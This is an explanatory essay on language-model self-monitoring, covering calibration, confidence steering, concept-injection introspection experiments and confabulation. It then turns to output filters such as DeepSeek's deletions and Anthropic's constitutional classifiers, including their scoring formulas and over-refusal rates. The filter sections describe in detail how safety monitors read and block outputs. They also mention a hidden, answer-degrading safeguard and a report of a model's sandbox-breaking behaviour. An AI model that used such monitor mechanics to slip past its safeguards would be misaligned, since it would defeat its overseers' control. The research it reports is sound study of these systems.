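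Researchers still don't agree on what causes the blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several training methods improve self-correction but provide no formal explanation of why producing an error should make it harder to detect.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

A model would spoil fewer right answers if it reconsidered only the ones it had reason to doubt. For that it needs some measure of its own confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence, and so on. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the average gap:

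calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) · |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

Here *n*ᵍ is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The error is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help find its mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

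Even an informative signal may not affect what the model does. Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, and test for a sense of uncertainty by letting them skip difficult trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method in the Delegate Game. A model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then tries to maximise the team's score by either answering each new question itself or passing it to the teammate.

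A model could do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone, without using information about itself. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, length and other signs of difficulty, then measured how closely the remaining variation in the model's choices matched whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test. The highest partial correlation among 17 models was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Ackerman replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options, the best model reached nearly 0.5.

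Recent models did better, but they still used the signal poorly. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four question sets.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer was wrong and must choose a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would say and avoid it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game and in a neutral version, in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Some may have succeeded by answering more randomly, but this did not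 explain the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### Changing a model's confidence

Ackerman's correlations cannot show that confidence causes a model's choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options:

1. The models had to pick an option. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the options, after adjusting the softmax temperature to improve calibration.
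2. The models could also decline to answer.
3. The researchers steered one model's activations to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold.

For GPT-4o, the adjustment in step 1 required a temperature of 4.1. A temperature that high flattens the probabilities a great deal, which means the original ones were far too confident.

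In step 1, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. In step 2, it could decline, and the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Declining at random would have left its accuracy about the same as in step 1. Its confidence in step 1 predicted which questions it declined about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or features of the wording did. That is good evidence for monitoring, because the researchers measured confidence before declining was an option.

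Step 3 used Gemma 3 27B, which declined to answer 28.2% of questions without steering. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This large effect is hard to interpret because the steering pattern may partly represent the option of declining. Kumaran and colleagues found the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over declining with questions on which it favored the two almost equally. If so, adding or subtracting the pattern would change how often Gemma declined even if confidence played no role. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the effect passed through confidence, but they measured confidence with the probabilities of the same five options, including declining.

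*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a steering experiment that is less open to this objection. The researchers took a pattern for the confidence that Gemma 4 31B reports in words and removed the part it shares with confidence calculated from probabilities. Steering with the remainder towards low confidence still made the model decline more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already rarely declined.

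Step 4 provides a different kind of evidence because it changes the instructed threshold for answering, not the model's confidence. GPT-4o declined more questions when the threshold was higher and when its original confidence was lower, as one would expect if it compared the two. But it did not apply the rule precisely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to decline as to answer.

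Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. This verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. In all four models, though, it helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the probabilities. The researchers suggest that the models evaluate their answers in a partly separate process. But two imprecise measurements of a single signal could produce the same result, just as two imprecise thermometers together measure the temperature better than one.

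### Detecting an error without correcting it

In Nelson and Narens's terms, a model that declines because its confidence is low shows both monitoring and control. But a model can have good control despite poor monitoring if it acts consistently on confidence that poorly predicts whether it is right. Gemma 3 27B's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, so it often declined questions it would have got right and answered ones it got wrong.

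A model can also fail to use internal information about whether its answer is right. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a reasoning model's activations whether an answer it had just reached was correct. A separate program could use the classifiers to stop the model early without loss of accuracy, so the model had kept writing after its activations indicated that the answer was right. The classifiers worked less well on new topics. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found the same year that reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. These models were often worse than ordinary models at declining unanswerable questions. Training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage declining, since a guess is sometimes right.

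Some people who work on AI safety conclude that reasoning models monitor themselves less than people do, and less well. They rely mainly on one direct comparison, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025). It compares 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud while working on 30 problems with 450 written solutions to the same problems from 15 open models. GPT-4.1 scored each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards, judging one's own knowledge, and evaluating progress.

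Nearly every element appeared in the models' solutions, but on ill-defined problems the models monitored themselves less than people did. When people went wrong, their transcripts became less coherent and contained more remarks about what they did or didn't know. The models' wrong solutions remained highly coherent, which makes their mistakes harder for a reader to notice.

The study supports the claim that models monitor themselves less than people do, at least on ill-defined problems, but its evidence that they do it worse is indirect. GPT-4.1 scored whether a kind of monitoring was present, not whether it caught a mistake. The study also compares people's speech with models' writing, and neither is a complete record of thinking. A model may monitor itself in its activations without writing about it, as people do when they hesitate without saying why.

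Li and colleagues also tried to improve the models' reasoning by giving them an outline based on successful solutions. The outline for a dilemma included identifying the conflicting positions, thinking of ways to resolve the conflict, and working out the consequences of each. On ill-defined problems, the outlines raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points but made weaker models less accurate.

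## Detecting thoughts that researchers plant

If the doctoral student asks the chatbot why it recommended Swarthmore, it will probably reply that it weighed the salary against the students and thought the students mattered more. That reply is weak evidence that it did, because the model learned to write from text in which many people describe how they made decisions.

A model's explanation of how it added two numbers can be very different from what it did. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, near 92. Others work like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promote an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding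 the tens. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add by whatever method gave the right token, and its training didn't require the two to match.

To test a model's reports about itself, researchers need to know something about its activations that cannot be inferred from the text. They can arrange this by planting something in the activations.

### Concept injection

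Jack Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, planted concepts in nine Claude models. The procedure, which Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls concept injection, is steering with a question about the steering added:

1. He asked the model "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He did the same with other words and subtracted their average, so that *v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words).
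2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that some trials would contain one and others would not.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, he added the pattern for bread to the activations at one layer.
4. In control trials, he used the same text and added nothing.

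A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time with 50 randomly chosen words. That rate is for the most effective injection strength and layer, with the layer about two thirds of the way through the network. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

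The order matters because steering towards bread makes any model more likely to write "bread". If Lindsey had only asked what the model was thinking about, it could have written "I am thinking about" and then whichever word the steering made more likely, without registering anything about its own state. Answering "yes" when asked about detection takes a further step, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey also checked that the same patterns did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

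Even when the model correctly reports a planted concept, it may invent other details in its reply. When Lindsey planted a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting and described it as overly intense. The experiment confirms that a pattern was present and roughly what it represented, but offers no evidence that it felt intense. The model also seems to need the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

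### A word put in the model's mouth

Users can write part of Claude's reply for it. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually said it had been an accident.

Claude could have recognized that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the conversation, since the word was a strange response to the sentence. To test whether Claude also consulted its earlier activations, Lindsey planted the pattern for bread in the activations from before the word. Claude then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect. The text was identical each time, so rereading cannot explain the difference.

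Lindsey interprets this as Claude checking what it said against what it had intended to say. He tested whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, to rule out that the planted pattern had overwritten it. But Claude may have read the sentence correctly and found "bread" a more natural association with it than before. It would then have been judging whether the word fitted rather than whether it had intended to say it. The effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the network, where planting a concept had not worked well in the first experiment. Claude therefore seems to have several narrow ways of checking its own activations rather than one general ability.

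### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the unsteered controls. (There were only 30 of these for Qwen, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would get through 30 controls without a false alarm about 6% of the time. But 9% is still far below 53.9%.)

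The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at the best layers, Qwen named it in 13.9% of replies and Llama in 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to name a word, so it seems to default to that word. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things. If Qwen could partly identify the planted concept, one would expect near misses instead, such as "cake" for "bread".

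Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is odd but can't identify it. On this view, when the models do name the concept, it is because the steering eventually pushes the word into the reply. Two other results fit this explanation. Correct names appeared later in the replies than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen reported a thought about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least when they had steered the later layers.

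Steering also produced false reports. At a setting where Qwen often detected planted thoughts, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied most on layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than it said yes to any of these other questions. Some of the 53.9% may still reflect a steered model's tendency to say yes to strange questions.

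*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish a planted thought from a strange prompt. In one condition, the researchers left the activations unchanged but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers added a third answer option, that the text had been manipulated, the models could not reliably tell injected thoughts from manipulated text.

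This is strong evidence that the models don't recognize interventions as interventions, but they may still detect something about their own state. A woman can notice that she is dizzy without knowing whether her medication or the merry-go-round caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also object that detection may involve no monitoring at all. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold would detect many interventions without representing its own states as states. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's ordinary processing, and they doubt that accurate detection alone could ever show that one exists.

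### From a planted concept to a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a planted concept leads Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". They found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default. A planted concept activates a great many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the point where it was planted. Some of these are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others represent things like interjections. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their usual activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into a run where they had planted nothing, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

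Detection involves more than a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes". Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the pattern *a* − *b* and its reverse, *b* − *a*, both triggered detection 23.3% of the time. A single direction *d* could not explain this, because the two patterns point opposite ways along it: *d* · (*b* − *a*) = −*d* · (*a* − *b*). Naming a concept relied mostly on different parts of the network, in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are separate. The gates respond more to some concepts than to others. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none.

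The ability to tell planted thoughts from nothing came from post-training, as the rates of "yes" for three versions of Gemma 3 27B show:

| Version | Concept planted | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with its pattern for refusing requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The original model said yes about as often whether or not researchers had planted a thought, so its 40% is not evidence that it detected one. The lower two rows come from a weaker setting than the one that gave 39.5%. Removing the refusal pattern may help because post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts.

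Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect planted thoughts to one kind of training by testing OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The ability appeared with direct preference optimisation, in which the model sees two replies to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Training the model to imitate good replies did not produce it. The pairs of replies did not have to be about any particular subject, so the model seems to have acquired the ability as a by-product.

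In small models, a "yes" can be entirely spurious. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how much planting a concept raised the score of "yes" over "no" in Llama-3.1-8B:

shift = (*z*(yes) − *z*(no) with the concept planted) − (*z*(yes) − *z*(no) without it)

They calculated this shift for the question about injected thoughts and for questions like "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was almost zero. Planting a concept therefore changed the model's tendency to report a thought about as much as its tendency to answer yes to questions like the one about the Moon.

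Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks in which a general inclination to say yes doesn't help. In the first, the model has to identify which of several sentences contains the planted concept, and in the second, which of two sentences contains the more strongly planted one. With five sentences, where chance is 20%, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model reached about 88% accuracy at its best setting and the 3-billion one about 65%, while the 1-billion model did no better than chance. Training on the first task raised the smallest model's average accuracy with ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the benefit carried over to the second task, where its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Since chance on that task is 50%, the evidence for a general skill is thin, although some settings reached 100%.

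Finding the altered sentence may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B. Before the network had any training, a simple probe on the activations at the end of the prompt identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Evidently, a disturbance leaves a trace of its location even in a network with random weights. By the end of the first stages of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model itself was right 89.6% of the time. A model that reports where someone disturbed it may therefore be using a signal that is easy to detect, and might still be unable to report how it adds 36 and 59.

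OLMo could locate a disturbance without any post-training, while Macar and colleagues found that the ability to say whether one was present depended on post-training. These results are compatible if post-training mainly makes "no" the default answer, which a disturbance can then change. Zou, Sun and colleagues combined the two tasks in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) by letting the model choose one of ten positions or "none". In three smaller models, they found one group of attention heads that affected whether the model reported a change and another that affected which position it gave. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different position, the models most often named that position instead.

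### Human confabulation

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the pair they chose, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation. Claude's account of addition and the guesses of "apple" both resemble confabulation.

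Research on choice blindness is more like the experiment with the word "bread". In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

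Claude usually disowned the planted word, whereas people usually accepted the swapped face. This doesn't show that Claude knows its own choices better, because the tasks differ too much. An unrelated word stands out more than a similar face. To make Claude accept the word, Lindsey had to change its activations as well as its reply. Claude then explained a choice it had never made, much as the people with the photographs did.

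People can deliberate and reflect even though they confabulate, so a model's confabulations don't prove that it can't. But they make its explanations poor evidence that it has deliberated or reflected.

### Doing something about it

A model that answers "yes, I detect an injected thought" and carries on as before has monitored itself, but reflection also requires it to change something in response. Models can learn to monitor themselves without learning to make such changes. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. Zou and colleagues add that detecting steering and resisting it were separate abilities.

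A model can also correct itself without introspection. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model kept mentioning the bridge. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes how the model sometimes detected the lapse and started over. But it could have done so by reading its own text, as any user could.

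*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can regulate their activations directly. It borrowed neurofeedback, in which people see a score calculated from their brain activity, such as a measure of fear, and try to lower it. The researchers chose a direction *w* among the model's activations and scored each sentence from *w* · *h*, where *h* is the model's activations on that sentence. They gave the model examples of sentences labelled by their scores. The model learned to predict the labels of new sentences and, to some extent, to shift its own score when told to.

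Singh and colleagues showed that the model could do this without access to its activations. Many of the sentences described good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. A model could work out that one label meant bad behaviour, then write about bad behaviour to change its score. A simple classifier that saw only the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted some of the labels as well as Llama did. When the researchers used a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

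They made the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked models how strongly they held competing beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the strength of its correct belief with 46% accuracy, and a classifier given only the names of the places and people involved reached 50%.

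Lindsey avoided part of this problem by fixing what the model had to write. He asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely its activations matched the pattern for aquariums:

similarity = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was higher when Claude had to think about aquariums than when it had to avoid thinking about them, but in the second case it was still slightly above the level for unrelated words. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer, so it did not affect the copied sentence. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction.

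So an instruction can change what a model represents without changing what it writes. This doesn't require the model to monitor anything. The instruction may cause attention heads to carry forward more information about aquariums without anything checking the result, just as a radiator can heat a room without a thermostat. Lindsey doubts that this ability requires introspection.

Later neurofeedback experiments used stricter controls. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested four open models on tasks they could succeed at only by using information that was not available from the text. The models showed significant control over their activations in some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's score can rise because it has learned from the conversation which sentences score well, because it chooses sentences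 using its own activations, or because it processes any sentence differently, whoever wrote it. Having another model write the sentences rules out the second explanation, because the writer has no access to the activations behind the score. The evidence that models can control their activations remains limited even in these stricter experiments.

To test for reflection, an experimenter would have to disturb the model partway through a task and see whether it compensates. The experimenter could tell Claude to copy a long sentence without thinking about aquariums, then briefly plant the pattern for aquariums midway. If Claude monitors and corrects itself, the pattern should fade faster than it does when Claude hasn't been told to avoid the thought. The experimenter could then repeat the test with the activity of Macar and colleagues' gates held at its usual level. If the pattern now lasted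 longer, that would suggest Claude had suppressed the thought in the first test because it had noticed it.

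## A filter that can only block another model's output

Many chat services check a model's output with separate software, and users have sometimes seen this happen. In January 2025, people who asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square saw it type out information about the 1989 massacre. The message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else" then replaced the answer. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported the same for questions about the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan's status disappear within seconds.

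The deletions seem to have come from software around the online model, although to a user they look like second thoughts. When Meyer ran a small version of the model on a laptop, it answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. This isn't proof, because the small version was a different network. An exchange in the NZ Herald is stronger evidence. After a series of deletions, DeepSeek returned to the Uyghurs, wrote that it was "confident" of the information it had provided, and gave an even more detailed answer, which vanished too. It would be unlikely to do this if it had reconsidered its first answer.

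Companies have reasons to want a check between a model and its users. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people within days of its launch in February 2023. Outsiders can only infer how DeepSeek's deletions work, but Anthropic has published detailed descriptions of its own filters.

### What Anthropic's filters read and do

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write requests and replies illustrating the rules, then trained two filters on these examples. One filter read the user's message, and the other read the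 reply as the guarded model wrote it.

The second filter produces a score *z* after every token. In one version, its estimate that the complete reply will be harmful is the highest probability so far:

*p*ₜ = max over *s* ≤ *t* of σ(*z*ₛ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

If the estimated probabilities of harm after the first three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the program stops the reply at the third token, even if the fourth would have made the sentence harmless. Sharma and colleagues used the maximum of these probabilities because the filter cannot undo a stop.

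Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a later version that reads the reply together with the user's message. A reply such as "about two hours, with the lid on" might concern soup or something dangerous, and only the question settles which. This version works in two stages. A probe reads the writing model's own activations at every layer as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate model built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the program combines the two scores:

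*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(separate model)

If the probe's score is 2 and the separate model's score is −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the threshold were 0, the reply would continue even though the probe's score alone is above the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's filters check everything it reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they can block a reply before it starts or partway through. By default, the program then re-runs the request on a less capable Claude model and notifies the user of the switch.

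When a filter blocks Claude's output, the developer's program receives a stop signal, usually with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the block before they continue. The model's next input then no longer contains the offending message or any other sign that there was a problem. A refusal that the model writes itself, by contrast, arrives as ordinary text and stays in the conversation.

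### How often the filters block harmless requests

Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues tested the later version for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on wrongful refusals. The improvement over the first version may be smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because a system of the older type that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison refused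 0.073% of production traffic.

Fable 5's filters were much stricter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and will sometimes catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

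Blocks have since become rarer. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the filter, which reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further reduction of about 55% in all blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. These figures include both correct and wrongful blocks, and someone would have to judge each blocked request to tell them apart.

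Users can see these blocks, but Anthropic had planned to hide a safeguard that applied to some AI development tasks. According to Understanding AI, the documentation Anthropic published with Fable 5 stated that answers on these tasks would be of lower quality and that users would see no sign of this. After an outcry, Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard would mislead anyone studying whether the model deliberates, because a poor answer would look like the model's own choice.

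### What blocking does to the probabilities

Suppose the doctoral student's chatbot can read her email, and a filter blocks any reply that reveals other people's private information. The model would write one of three drafts:

- With a probability of 0.5, it recommends Swarthmore and mentions a future colleague's illness, which it found in an email.
- With a probability of 0.3, it recommends Chicago because of the salary.
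- With a probability of 0.2, it recommends Swarthmore because of the students.

The filter blocks only the first. If the program shows a refusal whenever this happens, half of all replies are refusals. It could instead discard the draft and have the model start again until a draft passes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of writing draft *x*, and let *Z* be the total probability of the drafts that pass. A passing draft can come up on the first try, or on the second after one block, or on the third after two, and so on:

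*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + (1 − *Z*) · *p*(*x*) + (1 − *Z*)² · *p*(*x*) + … = *p*(*x*) / *Z*

Blocked drafts get a probability of zero. Here *Z* is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the probabilities of the other two drafts rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The model needs 1/*Z* = 2 drafts on average to get one that passes.

| Reply the student sees | No filter | Filter, no redraws | Filter with redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
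| Swarthmore, with the private email | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chicago, for the salary | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Swarthmore, for the students | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Refusal | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The two surviving drafts stay in the proportion of 3 to 2, because dividing both by *Z* cannot change their ratio. The filter does not favor either draft, but it reverses the advice the student is most likely to hear. Without the filter, she would hear "Swarthmore" 70% of the time, and with redraws she hears "Chicago" 60% of the time. Neither job has become better or worse. The advice changes because the filter blocks the most common argument for Swarthmore, which happened to include someone's medical history.

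The proportion holds only if the model starts again from the beginning. Suppose the first two drafts open with the same sentence about money and the third opens differently. If the program keeps the opening and redraws only what follows, every reply that would have become the first draft becomes the second. Chicago's probability is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and Swarthmore's is 0.2, a proportion of 4 to 1. Where the program resumes therefore affects which job the chatbot recommends, even though the filter still hasn't compared the drafts.

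Anthropic's program does not redraw from the same model by default. It asks another one, which makes the result a mixture:

*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · pass(*x*) + (1 − *Z*) · *q*(*x*)

Here pass(*x*) is 1 if draft *x* passes and 0 otherwise, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the second model writes *x*, assuming all its replies pass. If the second model recommends Swarthmore 80% of the time, the student hears "Swarthmore" with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

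### Why it looks like censorship

A filter that can only block another model's output is like a newspaper censor who strikes out an article. The censor does not deliberate with the journalist by doing this, because she wrote what she thought best and the censor only compared it with a list.

When a filter blocks a model's output, the model receives no reasons. DeepSeek could confidently repeat its answer about the Uyghurs because nothing in its behaviour reflected the deletions. A developer who follows Anthropic's instructions removes the message that triggered the block, so even a model capable of taking the block into account could not do so.

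Another reason is that the formula has no step for reconsidering the remaining drafts. By contrast, someone who found that she could not use her best argument for Swarthmore might ask whether the case for Swarthmore still stood without it.

The verdict also concerns a single text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, is an open filter that uses the activations of a small network to calculate, after each token of a reply, the probability that the reply is unsafe. The network's only input is a definition of safe and unsafe replies, a list of 27 categories, the user's prompt and the reply so far. A draft's score therefore doesn't depend on whether the next draft would be better or worse.

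### Why it might be deliberation

One can reply that the censor's critic has looked at the wrong system. The student is talking to the whole service, not just the writing model. The service lets only some drafts through, and if it replaces blocked drafts with new ones, it does select a reply.

People also rule out options one at a time for a single reason. The student might cross off every job more than an hour from her sick father without comparing it with any other, and this would be part of her deliberation. Dennett's two-stage picture also separates the process that proposes considerations from the one that discards or weighs them, and he did not require the two to exchange reasons.

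A further argument comes from experiments on people who cancel their own movements. Before a voluntary movement, activity in the brain's motor areas builds up slowly, a pattern called the readiness potential. The physiologist Benjamin Libet concluded from experiments in the 1980s that the brain begins such movements unconsciously, but he thought the conscious mind could still veto them. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* gives the example of a person who feels an urge to hit someone but can suppress it. Most people would credit her with the restraint even though she did not choose the urge.

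Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how late a person can cancel a movement. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, participants could press a button with one foot at any time from about two seconds after a green light came on. They earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. Later, a computer trained on each participant's recorded brain activity turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Participants could still cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett that put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds.

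*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reports that a car could brake about 130 milliseconds sooner if it responded to the driver's brain signals instead of waiting for the pedal, which at 100 km/h would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. But the car might then act on an intention that the driver was about to drop, and the driver would lose the chance to cancel. So a late veto is useful, because it lets a system stop an action it would otherwise carry out.

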